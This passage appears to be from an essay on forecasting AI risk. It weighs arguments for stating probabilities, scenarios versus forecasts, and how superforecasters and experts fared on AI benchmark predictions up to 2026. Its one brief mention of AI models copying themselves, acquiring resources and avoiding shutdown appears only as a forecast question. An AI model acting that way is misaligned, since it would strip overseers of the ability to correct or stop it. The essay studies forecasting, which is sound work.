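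Lifland and Hickman are right that no plan works in every scenario, so someone has to decide which possibilities to leave out. But a rough estimate may be enough for that decision. A planner who thinks AGI by 2030 is too likely to ignore can prepare for it without deciding whether the probability is 15% or 25%.

### What words leave unclear

Hickman's essay includes a chart from the intelligence scholar Richards Heuer, who asked 23 NATO officers what probability they took various phrases to mean. Their answers for a single phrase often differed widely. Alexander points out that "very unlikely" describes both people reaching Pluto by 2050 and people reaching the Andromeda galaxy, although the first would take extraordinary luck and the second would take new physics. A speaker can invent more phrases to separate the two, but then has to explain how they rank, whereas percentages are already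 ordered.

Hickman uses this argument against Narayanan and Kapoor, who she says call AI risk "negligible". This is a little unfair, because they wrote that governments should choose policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", which leaves open whether it is. But they also wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and she reasonably asks "by how much?"

Experimental evidence also supports precise numbers. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into bins that matched common verbal expressions, which made the forecasts less accurate. Alexander relies on such findings to answer the charge of false precision, saying that the last digit of a superforecaster's 23% carries information. That evidence covers only questions like those in the tournaments, but the argument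 about clarity doesn't depend on it, because a listener learns more about the speaker's belief from "5%" than from "unlikely", even if the belief is wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people misread numbers as well. They think forecasters turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. For example, Lina Khan bewildered experts when, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, she described her views on AI as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that figure is about a thousand times what they would call techno-optimist, which puts their limit at roughly 0.015%.

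The example is at least as good an argument for stating probabilities as against it. If Khan had said only that she was an optimist, nobody would have discovered that her idea of optimism included a 15% chance of doom. Her number let people see that they disagreed about whether 15% is small, though it didn't settle the question.

### Finding where people disagree

Karger wants debates about these risks to have "a reference set of probabilities". A newcomer could then say she is much less worried than the people in a report, or that they missed something important. He compares this to US economic forecasts. Researchers have regularly surveyed professional forecasters about inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s, so anyone can see how expectations have changed.

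Economists use those surveys to learn what people expect and, after a few months, who was right. A series of AI risk estimates could serve only the first purpose for a long time, so the comparison holds only for that use. Karger seems to accept this, since he says of experts and superforecasters that "they might both be wrong".

Stating probabilities helped his institute identify the source of a disagreement in a later project, which brought together 22 people with opposite views of AI. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the skeptics put it at 0.1%. But they gave almost the same chance, 88% and 90%, that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically important work by then. When the researchers asked about a broader set of AI disasters over the next 1,000 years, the worried group said 40% and the skeptics said 30%. The skeptics evidently didn't believe that people would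 keep AI safe forever, and much of the disagreement was about timing. That would have been hard to discover if the groups had only called themselves "concerned" and "unconcerned".

Hickman adds that numbers let people say in advance how they would react to news. She imagines a skeptic who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at about one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. The skeptic sees a 1% chance that AI will enable a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and the worried person sees an 80% chance. When the attack happens, the skeptic raises her estimate of the risk of catastrophe to one in a thousand, while the worried person moves only to 10.2%. Hickman argues that the size of each change reveals what that person had been expecting.

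It is possible to check whether these figures fit together. Before the attack, a person's estimate of catastrophe has to equal the average of what she would believe with the attack and without it, weighted by the chance of each:

P(catastrophe) = P(attack) × P(catastrophe if attack) + P(no attack) × P(catastrophe if no attack)

| | Skeptic | Worried person |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the attack | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% |
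| Chance she gave the attack | 1% | 80% |
| Estimate after it, in Hickman's example | 1 in 1,000 | 10.2% |
| Highest estimate consistent with the first two rows | 1 in 10,000 | 12.5% |
| What she must believe if no attack comes | no possible value | 9.2% |

Only the worried person's figures are consistent. The skeptic gives a 1% chance of an attack and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it happens. Together these imply at least a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, ten times her total estimate of one in a million. To keep the one in a thousand figure, she would have had to start at one in 100,000 or higher, or put the chance of an attack at 0.1% or lower. Hickman calls the skeptic's change "a 10x update", but it is a thousandfold one. A tenfold update, to one in 100,000, would have been consistent.

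The mistake doesn't undermine her general point. The less likely someone thinks an event is, the more it can change their estimate, and an event they thought had a 1% chance can raise an estimate by a factor of at most 100. The skeptics in Karger's project gave figures within this limit. They saw about a 1% chance that by 2030 an independent evaluator would find AI models able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and said that such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%.

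Readers can find Hickman's mistake only because she used numbers. If she had written that the skeptic would become "far more worried", they would have had nothing to check. But she is a forecasting professional defending the use of probabilities, and her example shows how easily plausible numbers can be wrong when nobody does the arithmetic.

### Reputations

Hickman's last main argument is that people who publish probabilities put their reputations at risk. The data scientist Sam Wang did this in 2016, when his model gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning the presidency. After she lost, he ate a cricket on live television. A commenter on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a post from April 2026, recalled that other people who had published figures near 99% defended themselves by pointing out that one-in-a-hundred events do happen. This defense is logically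 correct, so one bad result can embarrass a forecaster but doesn't prove that her probability was wrong.

Fear of embarrassment does even less to discipline forecasts of AI catastrophe, because most people giving estimates for 2100 will die before anyone can check them. Hickman is mainly concerned with nearer-term questions. She thinks people who are repeatedly surprised by the pace of AI progress should lose credibility when they dismiss AI as hype.

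Publishing the reasoning behind a forecast can expose errors long before the outcome is known. Lifland has defended the *AI 2027* timelines model as the "least bad" one available, partly because publishing it let other people criticize it. After titotal criticized it, the AI Futures Project paid him $500 for finding mistakes, including a graph that didn't faithfully represent the model. The group also dropped one of its arguments for accelerating progress. Lifland first wrote that the critique wouldn't change the group's median date significantly, then edited his reply to say that it plausibly would. These corrections were possible only because titotal had a model to examine, and a p(doom) published without its reasoning gives critics little to check.

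### Where defenders start trusting the number

None of these arguments is a reason to believe a particular estimate. Defenders of probabilities sometimes move from arguing that estimates should be stated to arguing that a particular estimate should be believed, and the shift can be hard to notice because it tends to happen in the middle of an example.

One of Hickman's examples is a Metaculus question, opened on 11 December 2021, about whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% four days later, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Over the same period, Foreign Policy ran a headline calling an attack unlikely, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility" and Al Jazeera published an article saying that it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. The Metaculus figures were easier to follow than the headlines.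 But Hickman also says that AI risk is "not so different" from the risk of escalation in that war, because people can revise both estimates as news comes in. The rising Ukraine forecast looks impressive because the invasion happened 11 weeks after the question opened. If the average p(doom) rises from 5% to 15%, people will learn that opinion has changed, but not whether it is closer to the truth.

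Alexander argues similarly using the Samotsvety team. He imagines it giving a 17% chance that Joe Biden will be impeached. He says this number is special because the team is well calibrated, other good forecasters would arrive at something similar, and an oil trader who used it would make more money than one who picked a number at random. If someone still refuses to call it a probability on philosophical grounds, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability". His own shmrobabilities are 17% for impeachment, 66% for people landing on Mars before 2050 and 20% for AI destroying all humans before 2100. He asks readers to treat all three "exactly like probability estimates".

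This answers the philosophical objection. If 17% is a meaningful statement about impeachment, then 20% is a meaningful statement about AI. But the 17% was special because it was backed by a record of accuracy on similar questions. The 20% has no such record, and it isn't Samotsvety's number. A reader who reaches the list right after the oil trader example could easily trust all three figures equally, although Alexander later says that people should hold probabilities about AI "more lightly".

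Alexander also defends citing other people's probabilities. When someone mentions that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gives a 20% chance of catastrophe, critics complain that a probability is no substitute for an argument. Alexander compares it to saying that climatologists believe in global warming, which points listeners to arguments they can read. The two statements are of the same kind, but people defer to climatologists for their measurements and tested models as well as their expertise. Whether Bengio's 20% deserves similar deference depends on what he has to support it.

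### How much evidence stands behind it

The most familiar objection to stating a single probability is that it doesn't show how much the forecaster knows. Alexander replies that it isn't meant to. He would give 50% for heads on a fair coin, on a coin biased in an unknown direction, and on an unidentified process whose outcomes a stranger has labeled "heads" and "tails", though he knows very different amounts about the three. Ordinary words have the same limitation. He would answer "no" if asked whether vaccines cause autism or whether drinking monkey blood does, though scientists have studied only the first question. Listeners who want to know how much evidence he has can ask.

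Forecasters can explain how much they know, but people often quote their numbers where readers can't ask them. Whether a 50% reflects knowledge or ignorance also matters to anyone who expects to learn more. After ten heads in a row, someone who knows the coin is fair should still say 50% for the next toss. Someone who thought every degree of bias equally likely should now say 11/12, or about 92%. Both started at 50%, but the second would have been foolish to make an irreversible bet before seeing a few tosses.

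Hickman's proposal that people say how they would update is a partial answer because it brings out this difference. A person who says "10%, but 2% if the next few generations of AI systems turn out to be easy to control" tells listeners much more than one who says only "10%". Hickman wrote in reply to a reader that she didn't think point forecasts did a very good job of explaining people's models of the world.

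Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a paper on this problem by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, both of whom also worked on the study of the 888,328 forecasts. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that estimates of the same risk can have very different implications for a decision-maker, depending on how confident the analysts are. Confidence here includes how good the evidence is and how much reasonable people disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI risk forecasts do badly on both. So some of the researchers with the best evidence for precise numbers also think that a probability should come with a statement of how confident the analysts are in it.

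Alexander argues less convincingly that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. Masrani and Chugg, who answered all five parts of his essay in the podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, were especially scornful of his use of 50%. One problem is that the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Equal shares give 50% if the choices are "AI destroys the world" and "it doesn't", but 33% if they are "AI destroys the world", "AI greatly improves it" and "AI changes little". A person who knew nothing would have no reason to prefer one list to the other. This matters little to Alexander's case, since he goes on to say that people know a good deal about the question.

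### Ranges instead of points

A forecaster who is unsure of her number could give a range. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, discuss a weather forecaster who can say only that the chance of rain tomorrow is between 50% and 70%. They call this an imprecise forecast and represent it as a set of probabilities that the forecaster considers possible.

Ordinary scoring rules can't reward a forecaster for reporting a range when all she can say is that the chance of an event lies between 50% and 70%. Under the Brier score, her best report is 50% if the true chance is 50%, and 70% if it is 70%. To choose between the two reports, she would need to know how likely each chance is, which she doesn't know. Earlier researchers proved that no fixed scoring rule can make an honest range the forecaster's single best answer.

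Singh and colleagues get around this by including the person who will use the forecast. She has to turn the range into a decision, perhaps by averaging or by planning for the worst case. If she announced her method, the forecaster would need to consider only the part of the range that it uses. So she announces several methods and the odds of using each, then picks one at random. The forecaster now does best by reporting the whole range truthfully.

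Their method shows that someone can score ranges fairly, but only after the outcome is known. For AI catastrophe, ranges lack a track record just as point estimates do. It is also harder to hold forecasters to a range. One who says "between 0 and 100%" can never be wrong, and one who says "between 1% and 30%" has committed to very little.

Anyone who uses a range to make a decision still has to choose a number in the end. Suppose a safety measure is worth adopting only if the risk is above 5%. Someone who believes the risk is between 1% and 30% can't tell whether to adopt it. If she plans for the worst case, she is in effect acting on 30%. A range is still more honest than a single number if she would be equally comfortable defending 2% and 20%, but she can also give a best guess. For AI risk, giving both is probably better than giving either alone.

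### Scenarios

Another option is to describe how the future might unfold without giving probabilities. Scoblic and Tetlock trace this practice to the RAND Corporation after the Second World War, where analysts had to plan for nuclear wars although no war between nuclear powers had ever happened. The physicist Herman Kahn invented case histories to give planners "ersatz experience". Modern scenario planners often start from an imagined future and work backward to the conditions that could have produced it. They hope to shake people's assumptions and don't claim to predict anything.

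Scoblic and Tetlock think the method has a serious weakness because a good story makes people mistake plausibility for probability. People may think a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause, though it can't be. Every added detail lowers the chance that a story will come true. If a scenario has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance of happening as written.

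They find forecasts too narrow. A forecasting question has to pass what they call the clairvoyance test, meaning someone who could see the future could answer it without asking for clarification. Forecasters can estimate the chance that a skirmish with the Chinese navy will kill at least two Americans by the end of the year. But officials want to know how much China will threaten US interests in the coming decades, and no such question passes the test.

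Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenarios with forecasts by giving forecasters a cluster of short-range questions about each scenario. They use four scenarios that RAND had described for China in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. The questions for "Triumphant China" included whether the country's economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023 and whether its state television network would overtake Voice of America among African viewers. No single answer should count for much, but if the forecasts for a whole cluster move in the same direction, planners have reason to take that future more seriously. As with Tetlock's early signs of AI job losses, someone still has to judge how much evidence each answer provides about the distant future.

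Hickman later worked on a similar method with two researchers at RAND. Another paper, RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, likewise treats forecasting as an addition to scenario planning and other established methods. RAND has since closed its public forecasting program, whose leaderboard Lifland topped.

Lifland himself now prefers scenarios to tournament-style forecasting. In April 2026, a former top-ranked user of the prediction site Manifold complained in a post that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without clearly improving any important decision. Lifland commented that he agreed "directionally" about tournaments. He was "much more excited" about work like *AI 2027* and Open Philanthropy's long reports, where people think hard about a subject and the main benefit comes from new ways of looking at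 it. But he expected tournament-style forecasts to become more useful as AGI gets closer, because important questions will be easier to word precisely and forecasters will have better trends to work from.

Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he has an obvious interest in this view, but his forecasting record gives it some weight. It also isn't an argument against stating probabilities. Carlsmith's long report for Open Philanthropy is mostly argument, and it still ends with a probability estimate.

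The same discussion later showed why a scenario's readers might want probabilities too. *AI 2027* describes robots filling "large parts of the ocean" by early 2030. The post's author offered to bet that they would occupy less than 20% of the ocean by the end of 2032. Lifland replied that he put the chance of their occupying more than 20% by then at perhaps 33%. Readers knew that the scenario was a fast case, but until the bet was offered, they couldn't know that Lifland, one of its authors, thought this part probably wouldn't come true even with almost three extra years.

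## Whether skill on short-range questions carries over to AI

Narayanan and Kapoor object that superforecasters earned their record on other questions, and use this to dismiss a 25% chance of AI catastrophe. People who think AI is very dangerous often make the same objection to dismiss a 1% chance. Part of the objection can be tested, because some forecasts about AI can now be checked against outcomes, and superforecasters and AI specialists answered many of the same questions.

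### Why some worried people won't defer

Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argues that superforecasters' views on AI risk should hardly change anyone's mind. He accepts four reasons for deferring to someone and thinks none of them applies to superforecasters.

| Reason to defer to someone | Larsen's view of superforecasters on AI |
|---|---|
| A visibly good record on the very subject in question | They have greatly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks |
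| Coming from a field that selects hard for true beliefs, as mathematics does | Tournaments select much less strictly |
| Consistently making sound arguments that change one's mind | Those he has talked to were reasonable but didn't know much about AI |
| Being honest and much more intelligent than oneself | The title is no better a reason to defer than a perfect score on the SAT, a US college entrance exam |

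Larsen says the main arguments he has heard from superforecasters are about base rates, such as how rarely new technology has driven anything like humanity extinct. He thinks AI is more like a new and smarter species than a normal technology, so he considers this the wrong base rate.

His demand for a track record on the same subject would also rule out deferring to him, because nobody has a record of forecasting AI takeovers. He seems comfortable with that. He thinks people generally defer too much and that groups reason better when their members work things out for themselves.

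A former Metaculus employee agreed with Larsen and was blunter. When he asked professional forecasters about AI risk, he often found that they were almost entirely unaware of the arguments for it and had no interest in learning them. When someone suggested that the forecasters might simply disagree, he answered that people who disagree understand an argument and have a reply to it, and that he hadn't seen the forecasters do either.

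Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, though. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report, a long argument for AI risk, still put the risk at 1%. Carlsmith, who had doubts about their record on longer-term questions, barely changed his own estimate in response.

### Habits that might not transfer

Nuño Sempere, a founder of Samotsvety with a strong forecasting record, argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) that excellent forecasters are an "imperfect fit" for long-term questions. On such questions, they get few chances to predict, check the result and improve. They may also have learned habits that work over months but fail over decades. For example, "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for a question that closes within months but could be terrible advice for one about 2050. Forecasters may not notice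 the problem, because they can see that an intuition works without knowing where it came from.

Sempere gives the example of a world with a 2% chance of a great pandemic each year, where one forecaster says 2% every year and another says zero. There is an 82% chance that no pandemic comes in the first ten years, in which case the forecaster who said zero will have the better score. A tournament held in those years would therefore probably pick the wrong person. Sempere suspects that something similar has happened with technology, since today's forecasters learned to forecast in a period he considers fairly stagnant.

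He also points out that the answer to what top forecasters think about AI can depend on which forecasters are asked. Samotsvety expected a greater transformation from AI than the superforecasters in the XPT did, although both groups had excellent short-range records.

Another problem is that most forecasters are hobbyists who research each question briefly, because scoring rules on sites such as Metaculus reward answering many questions and the pay is poor. Brief research may be enough for an election, but Sempere worries about questions that need deep study. He quotes the programmer Dan Luu's review of old predictions about technology. Luu found that the more accurate predictors knew their subject deeply and learned from past errors, while people who applied one big idea to everything did badly.

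Sempere's criticism also applies to specialists. He thinks people may not have considered the right hypothesis about AI, and careful updating can't raise the probability of a possibility nobody has considered. His example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization Yudkowsky co-founded, which has long worked on the dangers of AI but failed to foresee the rise of large language models. Sempere still thinks forecasting "does OK" compared with the alternatives.

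Eli Lifland wrote in 2024 that he thinks the specialization and complexity of a question matter more than whether it is short-term or easy to resolve, which is how people tend to describe the questions superforecasters are good at. A grantmaker deciding whether to fund an organization is forecasting how the grant will turn out, and Lifland expects superforecasters would do significantly worse at this. Choosing the best move in a chess game is also a kind of forecast, and nobody would ask a geopolitical forecaster to do it. He imagines a spectrum from geopolitics to chess and says it is very unclear where long-term AI forecasts belong on it.

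Lifland also thinks the title of superforecaster is less exclusive than it sounds, because few people ever make the hundred or so forecasts needed to earn it. Lifland, who works in AI safety himself, guesses very roughly that 30% to 60% of people working full-time on AI safety could become superforecasters if they put in the time.

### Replies in favor of deferring

One reader who shared some of Larsen's doubts thought Larsen had left out the best case for superforecasters. A forecast about AI's effects depends on what the technology can do, how governments regulate it and how quickly businesses adopt it, and no one has a verified record on all three. The reader wrote that a "domain expert" on such a question is often just someone with strong opinions about a complicated subject. If nobody's expertise can be checked, the cases for specialists and superforecasters are both weaker, and a combined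 estimate from many fairly independent people is probably better than one person's theory. He thought people who find no clear expert are much too quick to trust themselves.

The reader also found part of Larsen's argument circular. Larsen decides what counts as good reasoning about AI, observes that superforecasters reason differently, and concludes that they reason badly. Larsen agreed that he was using his own views to dismiss theirs, but didn't accept that this was circular. He said one good reason to defer to people is that they make arguments he judges to be correct, and that superforecasters hadn't made such arguments.

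The charge of circularity applies to Larsen's complaint about superforecasters' arguments, because someone who thinks of AI as a normal technology would find those arguments sound. His complaint about their record avoids the charge, because people on either side can compare what superforecasters predicted with what happened. The reader accepted that superforecasters had done poorly on AI benchmarks and that people should trust them somewhat less as a result, but he asked for someone to "work through the math" on how much less.

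### How forecasts about AI turned out

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran the earliest careful test, collecting forecasts of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, where the actual score was far into the upper tail of their forecasts. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters still guessed too low.

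The XPT allows a larger comparison. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions in 2022, and the outcomes of 38 were known by the time its organizer, the Forecasting Research Institute, published *What did forecasters get right and wrong* in 2025. Four of the questions concerned AI's performance on tests. Three covered written benchmarks, and the fourth asked when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

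| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
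| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** | |

The results surprised both groups, but they surprised superforecasters more than experts. The ratios in the last column can be used for the calculation that Larsen's critic asked for. If the four results were independent, the ratios could be multiplied, and the outcomes would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' view of AI progress as on the superforecasters'. A reader who initially thought the superforecasters' view was four times as likely to be right should then favor the experts' view by about 16 to 1.

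But the results aren't independent, because they all happened for the same reason, that language models improved faster than people expected. If the results count as one surprise, with a typical ratio of about 3, the same reader should still favor the superforecasters slightly, by 4 to 3. The right answer lies between these extremes, probably nearer the second. The four questions are a good reason to trust superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress, but not to ignore them.

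On other subjects, the superforecasters' caution helped them. Both groups greatly overestimated progress in climate technology, but the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

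This pattern fits Sempere's suspicion. Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both fields, which made them more accurate on climate technology, where little changed, and less accurate on AI, where a lot did. The pattern also bears on Lifland's claim that the subject matters more than the distance in time. Both sets of forecasts covered about the same period, roughly two or three years, so a simple decline in skill over time can't explain the difference. Specialist knowledge can't fully explain it either, since the experts did worse on climate technology.

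Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters in the tournament couldn't beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not trend extrapolation.

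### People who follow AI closely

The AI 2025 survey shows how people familiar with AI did over a shorter period. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, recruited 421 forecasters through social media and its newsletter and asked them to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior people with some experience in AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

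| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
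| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark results well. Their task was easier because they were looking only one year ahead, and OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% around the time the survey opened. Their success is therefore not directly comparable with the superforecasters' failure in the XPT, where participants had to forecast beyond the release of ChatGPT and later developments.

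The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory, underestimating revenue by nearly half and overestimating public concern by a factor of three. Epoch AI considers several possible explanations for the revenue error, including an out-of-date starting figure. Starting from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, forecasters who expected revenue to triple would still have predicted only $19 billion. The forecasters expected AI sales to grow much more slowly than they did, even though they also expected AI to transform the world within years.

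Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey and Peter Wildeford fourteenth, and some people have treated the top places as a reason to listen to those who won them. One of the survey's organizers has warned against this, because results on so few questions only weakly distinguish skill from luck.

### The expert panel and the state of AI in late 2026

The most sustained effort to collect AI forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute began it in 2025 and every month surveys experts, superforecasters (about 60) and a large sample of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. If the chance is the same each year, 60% over 15 years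 works out to about 6% a year.

AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026. Earlier that summer, top human and AI forecasters had put the chance of this happening within the year at 5%, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026). Many other people were further off. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054.

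A single miss on an event given a 5% chance proves little, but forecasts of AI capabilities have repeatedly been too low. Benjamin Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, compared its forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel did, but AI reached 94% by September. He had also forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, again well above average, but AI reached 53% a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

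According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and AI experts did somewhat better. He thinks the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but that someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done quite well. He also thinks *AI 2027* has done well, citing its authors' estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

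This is one panelist's selection of questions, not an official scoring, but he includes his own failures and some cases where forecasters did well. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread percentages. On a benchmark where AI scores very low, going from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects another two-point gain will guess far too low. Both mistakes are easy to correct, and he says his forecasts improved once he corrected them.

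Superforecasters have changed their minds as well. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which superforecasters and experts both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Superforecasters also gave an earlier date than experts, 2028 rather than 2030, for when AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours.

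Even so, AI nearly reached one of their forecasts before the survey closed. The panel predicted the length of the longest tasks AI would complete at that success rate by the end of 2026, as measured by METR, an organization that tests AI models. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by December. On May 8, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

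Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute and founded it with Tetlock and others, wrote in 2026 that he had been "underwhelmed" by how accurately typical experts and superforecasters predict AI capabilities. He said both groups often underestimate progress, with some exceptions. He thought it was useful to have documented the mistake, but said it would be much more helpful to know whom to trust. His institute is now trying to identify the best AI forecasters from their results on LEAP.

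That approach is more promising than comparing whole groups, because superforecasters disagree widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030, well above the group's low median. If some of them forecast AI consistently well, their credibility on AI will rest on their record of forecasting it.

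### From benchmarks to catastrophe

Larsen and others worried about AI can fairly say that superforecasters have a poor record on AI capabilities, but that doesn't show that these critics' own estimates of catastrophe are any better. Forecasting a benchmark score mostly means judging how fast a measured trend will continue, while a forecast of catastrophe depends on what goals AI systems will have, whether people will notice a problem in time and what governments will do about it.

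To look for a link between short-range and long-range forecasting skill, the XPT's organizers sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate.

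This result is evidence against any claim, from either side, that good forecasters share its view of the danger. It is weaker evidence that accuracy and views of the danger are unrelated. If participants hardly differed in skill, luck would account for much of their ranking on 38 questions and could hide a real connection. The ranking also mixes AI with subjects such as hydrogen prices, and accuracy about hydrogen is little evidence of good judgment about whether AI will turn on people.

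The AI 2025 survey found a similar result using only questions about AI. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored only slightly lower than those who expected them later. One reason is that people can agree on how benchmark scores will change but disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades. Erdil's view doesn't require slow progress on benchmarks, because he considers them weaker evidence of how close AGI is.

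Four of the survey's questions were more closely related to catastrophe, asking whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. The company dropped one area, persuasion, and raised its ratings in the other three.

| Area | Change in rating | Median forecast that it would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | low to medium | 60% |
| Model autonomy | low to medium | 65% |
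| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | medium to high | 30% |

The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26 on these three questions, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% to each. Three questions are far too few to prove a lack of skill. But this group, which did well on benchmarks and worries a lot about AI, did no better than chance on the questions closest to its worries. Its largest error was to underestimate the danger. Many forecasters wrongly doubted that AI could help people with little training make weapons.

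Correcting for the benchmark misses also makes little difference to the superforecasters' estimate of AI risk. Those who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave an 80% chance that people could build advanced AI by 2070. If they were too cautious and the chance is really 100%, their overall risk estimate rises from 1% to 1.25%, assuming their other answers stay the same. They disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about whether powerful AI systems would do enormous damage and then take over permanently, and benchmark scores are not direct evidence about that.

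But the other answers might change too. If AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2060, people will have much less time to learn how to control it, and a forecaster who thinks the risk is low because people will have time should raise her estimate by more than a quarter. Repeated surprises in one direction also give her reason to doubt her general picture of AI, which shaped her answers to the later questions too. Superforecasters who were wrong about the Olympiad should therefore be less sure of 1%, though the scores don't show whether they should move to 2% or 20%.

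So far, superforecasters' estimates of AI's importance seem to have risen more than their worry about it. LEAP asked its panelists in 2025 and again in 2026 to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means an impact like that of electricity and 10 means one comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters' ratings rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Yet about 70% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts.

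### AI systems as forecasters

The same dispute has begun over forecasts made by AI. The main evidence comes from a benchmark that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute introduced in *ForecastBench* (2024). The benchmark automatically generates questions about future events, so an AI can't have seen the answers in its training data. Half of the questions in each round come from prediction sites, and the other half are about regularly published data such as share prices and economic statistics. In 2024, expert human forecasters beat the best language model.

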